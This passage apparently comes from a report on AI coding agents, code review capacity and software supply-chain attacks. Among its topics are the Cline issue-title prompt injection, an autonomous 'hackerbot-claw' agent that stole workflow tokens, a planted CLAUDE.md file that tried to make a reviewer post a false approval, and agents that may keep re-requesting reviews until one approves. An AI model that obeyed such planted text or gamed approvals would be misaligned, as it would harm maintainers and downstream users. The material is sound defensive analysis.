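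Besides capping open pull requests, the project asked agents to contribute only under meaningful human oversight. Maintainers now use a script to label prolific authors who probably put little effort into each change. They close those authors' pull requests sooner if comments go unanswered or the replies are plainly an agent's. Contributors now run tests in their own forks, using their own allowance of GitHub's machines.

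Only the move to forks has a measured effect. Before the move, test jobs waited more than seven hours to start on the worst days, and the move brought CI times back down to minutes. The number of open pull requests was still climbing at the start of December, and there is no way to tell whether it would have climbed faster without the other measures.

Lamb also began to check pull requests that others had already approved, since some maintainers seemed to approve changes only because an agent had. He now asks for revisions much more often. One author cut a change from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after several requests to read the code comments and explain them in plain words. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191.

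His third example shows why someone has to look beyond individual changes. Several contributors sent patches to change how DataFusion handles subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a design for the general case.

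### A company that doubled its output

Companies can't turn away their own engineers as they might turn away strangers, so colleagues have to review the extra changes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

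The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI tools. They subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months, so that a busy season would not look like an effect of AI. Their estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

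The total number of pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more people writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
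| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of those approvals follow a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. This is reassuring about serious, visible breakages, but it is weaker evidence about overall quality, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. The rate leaves out undiscovered security holes, features the owners never wanted, code that works but is hard to maintain, and faults that developers fix with a new change instead of a revert.

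The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that developers made 1.4 times as many reverts while opening 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share fell even though the number rose. They also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository within one or two weeks of merging AI-written work. They found no increase relative to new features, but they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

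Review has also become thinner outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests from early 2024 with those up to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use and a somewhat smaller share of AI-assisted ones. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on changes without detectable AI use, and to 36% on AI-assisted ones. Part of that fall could come from longer code rather than less careful reading.

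### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub now lets its own AI reviewer supply an approval that used to require a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by Copilot includes an assessment of whether the change is ready. The assessment doesn't count towards the approvals a repository requires. An actual approval does, if all of these conditions hold:

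1. The enterprise account, if there is one, lets its organisations use the feature.
2. The organisation has turned it on for the repository, or has left the choice to the repository's administrators and they have turned it on.
3. The administrators allow Copilot to approve changes to the file paths in question.
4. Copilot has submitted an approval, not just a favourable assessment.
5. Nobody has pushed new commits since then.

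The feature is off by default. If a repository requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, a change can merge when no one but its author has read it, and the author may have read little of what an agent wrote. An administrator could use the path setting to limit this, letting Copilot approve corrections to the help pages while people keep approving changes to payments, logins and the CI configuration.

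### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Whether such an approval should count depends partly on how many faults the reviewer misses. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer had spotted the bug before the merge in half of them, and somebody found it afterwards in the rest.

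The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, at an average cost of about $3. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7% overall. Human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%, though this figure depends on the researchers' decision to draw half the bugs from those humans had caught and half from those they had missed. The benchmark excludes bugs that nobody ever found, so the true rates are probably lower.

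*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) reports much worse results with older models. The best found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, so a team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound may badly overrate it. The two benchmarks' results are closer than they seem, because the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* had all escaped review the first time, and Opus 4.6 scored 36.4% on bugs of that kind in the other benchmark.

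Claude Opus 5 will not do as well everywhere. The models that Yang and colleagues tested performed up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. The models were also worse at reviewing large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file. They nearly always opened the faulty file but often misdiagnosed the bug, and they rarely ran any code. In one case, every model accepted a wrong condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described its intended behavior.

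False alarms also take up people's time, since somebody has to read them. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models review short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs either way.

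False alarms are more of a nuisance when fewer submissions have bugs. If ten programs in a hundred have bugs, the fuller review would flag nearly all ten, plus about five correct programs. If only one in a hundred has a bug, it would raise about six false alarms for each real bug. Its proposed fixes help with the real bugs, since 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests.

Real pull requests are harder to review than short programs with clear requirements. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines how developers responded to reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews and rejected 56.3%. They rejected as invalid 35.8% of all reviews about functional defects. They rejected other reviews because the advice conflicted with the project's conventions, which a reviewer can't know unless they are written down.

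### Whether models favour their own code

A model might review code too leniently if it could recognise the code as its own. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming tasks, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solutions when it compared pairs without being told who wrote them. This preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and other marks of style, so it may have been a preference for well-documented code.

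In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated patches as more correct and less risky when the patches appeared to be their own work. They also approved insecure patches more often, especially when the patch appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. A team can easily avoid most of this bias by starting the reviewer in a new session and not telling it who wrote the change.

Choosing a reviewer from another company is not always an improvement. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review the solutions. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return a final version of the program. These are the shares that passed the tests:

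| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. Claude repaired three and broke three when it reviewed its own. The model that programmed better also reviewed better, regardless of which model had written the draft. A reviewer that only comments would do less harm, because the author can ignore a bad suggestion.

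### Stacked reviewers and shared blind spots

Cursor uses several reviewers on the same work. Lin writes that in the SQLite project, one reviewer saw the worker's full transcript, another only the finished work and another only the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers with different models and personalities. Lin reports that no single reviewer caught everything, but that reviewers with different weaknesses caught more together.

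The hope rests on simple arithmetic. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In general, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer misses exactly what the first misses and adds nothing.

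Adding reviewers doesn't help catch a fault that none of them can recognise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 faults break a rule that no reviewer knows. Each reviewer misses those 100 and, independently, another 100 of the remaining 900, for a miss rate of 20%. Two reviewers together miss about 111 faults and three miss about 101, and adding more can't bring the total below 100. Three reviewers with the same miss rate but fully independent misses would together miss only eight.

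Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often two models miss the same errors. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. In a new session, Opus found 56 of the errors, while GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. At that correlation, if two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, nearly 9% of faults would get past both.

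Pairing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review still found more errors than pairing it with a second Claude review (85 compared with 64). But two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain much of the gain. A program matched comments to errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

Yang and colleagues found little benefit from combining reviews. A single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer caught 57.3% of the bugs in their study. Pooling three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and pooling reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Both approaches cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. If three reviewers of that quality missed bugs independently of one another, together they would catch about 92%. The agent that combined the reviews may have dropped some correct findings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Telling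 one reviewer to be more comprehensive raised its score to about 63% at almost no extra cost.

Some errors get past every AI reviewer because they all lack the relevant knowledge. For *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted errors that broke specialist rules and had four AI reviewers check the code five times each. One function ignored a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed the error. Another function swapped two legally required fuel reserves for aircraft. Claude defended the wrong figures in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Tests written from the rules caught every planted error, but whoever wrote them knew where the errors were.

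The three views in Cursor's system address a different cause, shared information. A reviewer who reads the author's explanation may believe it, as the models in Yang's test believed the misleading comment. Showing the reviewer only the code avoids this problem, but the reviewer may then not know what the change is for. It therefore seems worth varying what reviewers see as well as which model they use.

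### Two approvals from one operator

Many projects require two approvals for important changes, on the assumption that two people will read the code and form separate opinions. An operator whose agents have separate accounts can satisfy that rule without involving anyone else. If the operator misunderstood the request, the agent that wrote the change and the two that reviewed it may all start from the same misunderstanding. They may also share a model and a set of instructions, and so miss the same errors.

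The operator can also request reviews until one approves the change. If an AI reviewer wrongly approves a certain bad change in 20% of runs, and each run is independent, three attempts will produce at least one approval 49% of the time and ten attempts 89% of the time. This can happen without bad intentions, because an agent told to get its change approved may keep making small edits and requesting new reviews. The danger is greater if somebody has hidden a fault on purpose.

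Projects should therefore count approvals by principal instead of by account, and should not count approvals from an author's own agents. At least one approval should come from a person who does not work for the operator and will be accountable for the decision. Within a single company, that could be someone from another team. AI review is still useful before a person approves the change, preferably by an agent that the project runs itself, with its own instructions, a new session and a record of every attempt.

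A project with a single maintainer can't get a second person's approval, and calling two agents' approvals independent doesn't solve that. Written tests, a day's delay before merging and a small trial release would probably protect the project better.

### Which changes people should read

The argument for reading only the risky changes starts with reviewers' limited time. Suppose a team receives 60 changes a day, each needs 20 minutes of review, and its reviewers have five hours between them. They can read 15 changes properly or spend five minutes on each of the 60. The second choice produces more approvals, but many will be like the silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues.

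It seems better to decide openly which changes can skip human review, as He and colleagues recommend, than to let tired reviewers decide by skimming. Yang and colleagues would allow fully automatic review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. A spelling correction could qualify, but changes to permissions, stored data, outside libraries or the tests themselves should still go to a human reviewer, as should large changes that touch many parts of the software.

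The argument for reading every change is that its risk is hard to judge otherwise. A three-line change can rename a field that invoices depend on, and an agent that sorts changes by their descriptions will be misled by a wrong description. Minor changes, like the patches to DataFusion's subqueries, can also add up to harm. People who read only the dangerous parts of the code may gradually lose their knowledge of the rest, which they need to judge those parts. Lamb says he knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

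A team that doesn't review some changes can check that judgement by reading a random sample of those changes in full. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a reviewer reads 50 and finds nothing wrong, as many as 6% of the skipped changes could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the sample also keeps somebody familiar with the parts of the code that get less attention.

Maintainers who read every change can merge only as fast as they read, so they must let the backlog grow or turn work away. That is probably the right choice for a query engine like DataFusion, where a wrong result may go unnoticed in other people's products for months. It would be hard to justify for an internal dashboard that a team can repair in an afternoon.

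## Malicious contributors and hijacked agents

Most bad changes are honest mistakes, and the author usually fixes them once a reviewer points them out. Some contributors hide a fault on purpose. Other attackers never face a reviewer, because they have stolen an account that can publish directly or found an agent that will act on what they write. Each of these attacks abuses trust that a project normally has good reason to give:

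| Attack | Trust it abuses |
|---|---|
| A newcomer sends a harmful pull request | The project reads or runs strangers' code before it knows anything about them |
| A contributor does good work for years, gains merge rights and misuses them | Good work in the past predicts good conduct |
| A thief uses a maintainer's account | Whatever an account does, its owner meant to do |
| An attacker alters a library that the project depends on | New versions from a known source are safe to install |
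| Misleading text gets an honest agent to act against its principal | The agent treats what it reads as information, not as orders |

GitHub's new caps on pull requests mainly restrict newcomers. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust, because most attacks on widely used software come through people or accounts that a project already trusts. The xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm both entered this way.

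### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool found on a great many Linux computers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years as a diligent and effective contributor. During this time other people pressed the project's founder, Lasse Collin, to add another maintainer, and Duo reports that researchers see this pressure as a critical part of the scheme. Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, according to The Intercept (2024), could then add code without anyone's approval.

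Jia Tan used this access to hide a backdoor in xz's compression library. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely, and several Linux distributions, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, had modified it so that it loaded this library. The backdoor checked for hidden commands at the start of a login session and would have let the attacker run any code on the server. It had reached some test versions of Linux before a developer, Andres Freund, discovered it. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, written at the time, he had probably found it before anybody exploited it.

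Jia Tan's record was excellent, so checking it would not have helped. Requiring someone else to approve every change might have helped, if that person had understood the code well enough to find a carefully hidden fault. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that two open-source foundations later warned of similar attempts to take over JavaScript projects. The backdoor was still available in August 2025, when researchers found it in a dozen Debian system images on a public download site. Debian's team declined to remove the images because it considered them historical.

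Coding agents could make this kind of attack easier because they can build up a good record quickly, but none of the 2026 attacks described below started that way.

### Shai-Hulud and the worms that followed

JavaScript programmers download most of their libraries from npm, a registry that GitHub runs. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains that the attackers used stolen maintainer accounts to publish infected versions of existing packages. Each infected package ran a script during installation that searched the computer for credentials. If the script found a token (here, a string that a program uses as a password) that could publish other packages, the worm infected those packages too. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. A second wave later that year behaved differently when it detected that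 it was running in CI, and could also destroy data.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told developers to use phishing-resistant login methods in its 2025 alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*. GitHub also restricted publishing on npm. Heise's *After major npm attack* reports that GitHub planned to allow publishing from a developer's own computer with two-factor authentication, with expiring tokens, or directly from a CI workflow that npm recognises. In December, GitHub added plans for a review period in which an owner must approve a package before anyone can download it.

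More worms followed in 2026. In May, attackers published, within six minutes, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack also reached companies that used the packages, such as Grafana Labs, although investigators found no evidence that anyone had altered the software Grafana delivers to its users. In August, a worm called ChainDrop infected over 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a package count more than three times as high. By October, Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) described such attacks as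 ordinary.

A coding agent that adds or updates a library runs the same installation scripts a person would, with whatever credentials are on its machine. A worm can steal little from an agent that works in an isolated workspace without credentials, but the agent may still write the infected version into the project's list of dependencies, and everyone who installs the project afterwards will get it.

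### How an issue-sorting agent exposed Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up an automated GitHub workflow in which Claude read and sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run operating-system commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that a stranger could therefore write an issue title that got Claude to run the stranger's commands.

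The issue-sorting workflow could not change Cline's code, but it could use the same cache as the nightly release workflow, which had the tokens for publishing new versions. All workflows in a GitHub repository can use this common cache, where they keep files to save time on later runs. Somebody who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the release workflow would then run them.

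Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. It also started replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so users escaped serious harm.

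The blog post that LWN quotes states as fact that the attacker obtained the token through an issue title. Cline says only that an attacker could have done this, and does not say who took the token or when. Its account does establish that the agent gave every GitHub user a possible route to the release process, and that someone later misused a token which that route could have exposed.

Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues and says that any future automation will be read-only, with no access to operating-system commands. After replacing a token, it now also tests that the old one has stopped working. In February it relied instead on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens.

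### An agent that attacked repositories

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw opened at least 12 pull requests to attack seven GitHub repositories, including ones belonging to Microsoft and DataDog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Pillar Security lists the model only as "claimed", and it is impossible to tell from the pull requests alone how much a person was steering the attacks. The most detailed report is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), whose author works for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The report gives the number of repositories where the attacker's code ran as at least four in one place and at least six in another.

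The worst damage was to Trivy, a popular program that scans software for security holes. One of Trivy's workflows had access to the project's secrets while running code from pull requests. Nineteen minutes after this workflow ran the bot's code, the bot used a stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository. Whoever had the token also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's code editor extension.

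Sharma concludes that the bot stole the token itself. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* says another account had probably stolen it the day before. It also notes that at least 33 workflows across the company's projects used the same token, which helps explain why one theft did so much damage.

Trivy had another security incident on 19 March, when a new version contained code that could steal credentials from GitHub workflows. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), a small number of Apache projects used Trivy in their builds to find security problems in their dependencies.

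### Untrusted text, secrets and write access

These attacks did not require a maintainer to merge anything, because the workflows started automatically when a stranger opened an issue or pull request or posted a comment. A workflow is most dangerous when it handles a stranger's text or code, has access to secrets, and can write to the project or send data elsewhere.

An agent decides what to do by reading text, so it can be misled even if its workflow contains no programming error. An ordinary script has to contain a mistake before somebody's text can turn into a command. If an agent reads new issues and can only suggest labels, a misleading issue may get it to suggest the wrong one. If the agent also has a publishing token and can post comments, the issue may get it to publish the token in a comment. Cline calls its own setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

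Checking each workflow separately isn't enough. Cline's issue-sorting workflow had no publishing tokens and its release workflow did not read issues, but the two shared a cache.

Automation also lets an attacker try more often and leaves defenders less time to respond. The bot tried six times in 18 hours to steal a token from awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, and succeeded on the last two attempts. Unsafe workflows are also easy to find. GitHub (2025) reported more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in the workflow files of 158,000 repositories, though many may be harmless.

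### Blocking one risky trigger

GitHub normally tests a pull request from a fork without giving it the project's secrets. The pull_request_target trigger instead starts a workflow with the project's own permissions and access to its secrets. This is useful for jobs such as labelling pull requests, which don't need to run the contributor's code. If the workflow runs that code, the contributor gains the same access.

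According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub would start blocking this trigger in public repositories on 2 December, a month later than first planned. Projects that need the trigger can allow it for particular workflows. Six of the bot's attacks show how far the block would help:

| Repository | What started the workflow | Would the block have stopped it? |
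|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | pull_request_target | Yes |
| Trivy | pull_request_target | Yes |
| ambient-code's platform | pull_request_target, and a comment for a second workflow | Only the first |
| Akri | A stranger's comment | No |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A stranger's comment | No |
| DataDog's scanner | A stranger's comment | No |

The block would not have protected Cline either, because Cline's workflow started when somebody opened an issue. The block also doesn't cover private repositories, and a maintainer whose workflow stops working may allow the trigger again without making the workflow safe. DataDog's response to the comment attack covers some of this gap. Within nine hours, its engineers had limited who could start the workflow to the project's own members and given several workflows read-only access to the code.

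### Agents that can only propose

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, is GitHub's system for running coding agents automatically in a repository. Its designers assumed that an agent would try to do things it shouldn't. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the system separates the agent from the permission to write:

1. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository and no secrets. A separate program adds the password for the AI model to the agent's requests, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can reach.
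2. If the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it submits a request, which the system holds until the agent has finished.
3. Other programs check the request. They reject any type of action that the workflow's author has not allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.
4. A separate job with narrow write permissions carries out the approved requests.

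GitHub (2026) adds that another job scans all proposed changes for threats before they take effect.

An agent without a publishing token can't leak one, however convincing the text it reads. It could still propose a harmful change that looks reasonable, so somebody has to review its pull requests like anyone else's. GitHub's description gives no figures on how many harmful requests the checks catch. Projects can also configure the system badly. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover agents with direct write permission or custom jobs that a project adds.

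### Short-lived credentials, signatures and provenance

Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the developers thought they had revoked it. Short-lived credentials prevent this. A release workflow proves its identity to npm and gets permission to publish for a short time, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget to revoke. Cline now publishes to npm only this way.

The TanStack attackers got around short-lived credentials by stealing one while it was still valid. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for secure software builds, explains how the attack combined several of the weaknesses above. A pull request from a fork used pull_request_target to run code with the project's permissions. That code altered a cache that the release workflow later used. During the release, the altered files took the workflow's new token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the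 infected packages.

Developers can also sign their commits with a private key, which makes it harder for someone else with push access to pass off a commit as theirs. A signature shows whose key was used, but it doesn't show that the code is sound. Jia Tan could have signed the backdoor. If an agent has access to its principal's key, the signature doesn't even show that the principal has seen the change.

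Build provenance is a signed record of the source repository and workflow that produced a package. It exposes fake versions built elsewhere, but it did not expose the infected TanStack packages, which had valid records because the attackers published them from TanStack's real release workflow.

SLSA grades build systems by how far users can trust these records. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted service to build the package and sign the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't influence another and that build steps can't access the signing key. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have prevented the TanStack attack, because the altered cache could not have reached the release workflow. But meeting Level 3 doesn't show that the source code is safe. If a trusted maintainer merges a backdoor, the system will still build it and sign an accurate record. SLSA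 has separate requirements for recording whether a change went through the required review, though these records can't show how carefully the reviewer read the change.

A simpler measure, an alert for any failed workflow run that publishes something, could have shortened the attack by hours. TanStack's tests had detected a problem, and both of the runs that published infected packages ended in failure.

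### One instruction file, many agents

Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which many projects keep in the repository. When hackerbot-claw attacked ambient-code's platform, it opened a pull request that replaced this file with instructions to vandalise the project's front page, push the change and post a false approval. The project's AI reviewer ran on the pull request's version of the code, so it loaded the attacker's file as if the maintainers had written it.

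The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to merge. The bot tried again with the instructions disguised as review guidelines, and Claude refused again. The workflow let Claude run only a few commands for reading and commenting, so even if the file had fooled it, it could not have changed the code, although it could have posted the false approval.

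In these attempts, a stranger's file reached an agent as trusted instructions, and one model twice refused to follow it. The larger danger is that if a maintainer merged the file, every later Claude Code session in the project would load it, as Claude warned in its review. This is an inference from how Claude Code works, since nobody merged the file. Two refusals are also weak evidence of how often models would obey.

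When many agents are running, even a small chance that each one obeys a harmful instruction would matter. If each of 200 sessions had an independent 1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But copies of the same model probably react alike, so an instruction might work on hardly any of the sessions or nearly all of them.

A bad instruction could also spread through the notes that agents share in systems like Agensh and Cursor's. If a bug report misled one agent, that agent's notes could mislead the rest without any outsider touching the repository. A central planner would not remove this danger and might make it worse, because if it read the same bug report, it could put the bad instruction into every worker's task. The published experiments with these systems did not include an attacker, so it is unclear how far such an instruction would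 spread.

Attackers have already targeted agents on developers' computers. The tampered Trivy extension contained prompts aimed at local AI agents and was available for about 34 hours, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

Projects should protect agents' instruction files as they protect their CI configuration. A code owner should have to approve any change, and reviewing agents should use only the version on the main branch. These rules would have prevented the reviewer from using the bot's file, but they would not stop a maintainer like Jia Tan.

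### Security flaws that agents write themselves

Agents also introduce security flaws when nobody is attacking them. Studies from 2026 disagree on whether they do so more often than people.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) used automatic scanners to examine a year of commits in 182 open-source projects. Per line of code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many possible security weaknesses as other commits, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Agents' changes to dependency lists also brought in slightly more known vulnerabilities per line. Xia and Miller identified agents by the names in commits, so some of the code counted as human probably had AI help, which may have made the difference look smaller than it is. Scanners raise false alarms, and the study does not show how many of the weaknesses an attacker could use.

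In the same study, the more pull requests a project merged without review, the more later changes its agents' code needed relative to human code. This is only a correlation, and it covers all later changes, not security fixes specifically. The project characteristics the researchers examined, including review, together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of weakness that was clearly more common in agents' pull requests than in people's. Passwords and other credentials written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of people's. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex and Cursor, so how often a project sees this problem may depend a lot on which agent its contributors use. This study counted pull requests with each type of weakness, while Xia and Miller counted all weaknesses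 per line, so both results could be right.

Most changes by agents don't seem to affect security much. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which prompt no discussion, and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. That figure includes any that fixed one flaw and introduced another. Asking an agent to work on security does not guarantee safe code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 such pull requests by agents and found recurring weaknesses, such as ways for an attacker to inject commands or reach files outside the permitted folder.

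The code already in a repository can strongly affect what agents write. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In one task, the similar code checked that data would fit into the memory set aside for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol copied the check. When the researchers removed the check from the similar code, the model left it out too.

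Across 20 such tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built successfully and resisted a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. All five models did worse with insecure examples, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate web application next to existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

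When the researchers asked the agents to review their vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw they had copied in 69.9% of cases. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the copying in those projects but did not stop it. In the web applications, telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect of insecure neighbouring code, and many projects give agents that instruction.

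The experiment did not include deliberate sabotage, but an attacker who got one insecure function merged might benefit if agents copied it into new code. Each copy could then become another example for agents to follow. When a project fixes a vulnerability, it should therefore also find and fix similar code elsewhere before agents copy it again.

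## Keeping the code true to what its owners meant

A codebase can drift from what its owners want without an attacker or a bug. An agent may add a feature nobody asked for, ignore a design rule, bring in another library, or build a second version of something that already exists, as the planners in Cursor's SQLite runs did. Each change works and the tests pass, so the drift can go unnoticed for a long time.

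### Five reasonable changes

Suppose a company has an internal website where employees can report misconduct anonymously. Employees log in to use the site, but the software never links a report to a name, and managers receive the reports once a week. The company has promised that nobody who reads a report can find out who wrote it. No test checks this promise. Over a few months, five people ask their agents for five changes:

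| Reason for the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| To answer the oldest reports first | Each report has a date | Each report has a time, to the second |
| To trace errors that users mention | The server log lists page requests and their times | The log also lists user names |
| To find a crash that happens once a month | The site deletes the log every night | The site keeps the log for 90 days |
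| To see how busy the site is | Only the administrator can use the log | A dashboard for managers shows totals from the log |
| To check a total that looks wrong | The dashboard shows only totals | Managers can open the entries behind each total |

A manager who reads a report sent at 14:03:27 can now look up who submitted a form at that second. This requires all five changes. A reviewer of the last change would see a useful addition to the dashboard, in code that does not mention reports. Git and a merge queue would accept all five changes.

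A test could catch the problem by submitting a report under a known name, then looking for that name and the time of the report in everything a manager can open. But whoever writes the test has to remember the promise.

Real projects have many unwritten rules like this. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted design rules from reviewers' comments on past pull requests in six open-source projects. They linked 1,787 of these rules to 495 issues and had agents try to solve the issues. On issues from Django and the mathematics library SymPy, the most successful agent passed the tests about three quarters of the time. It passed the tests and satisfied every applicable design rule 35% of the time. For another 21% of its patches, none of the linked rules applied. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules. AI models judged compliance,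 and human experts agreed with about 81% of a sample of their verdicts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

One of the Django issues concerned duplicate results from a database. Years ago, a developer fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The fix passed every test and the maintainers merged it. They later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django supports, and took nearly ten years to settle on a different solution. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

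### How open-source projects record what they want

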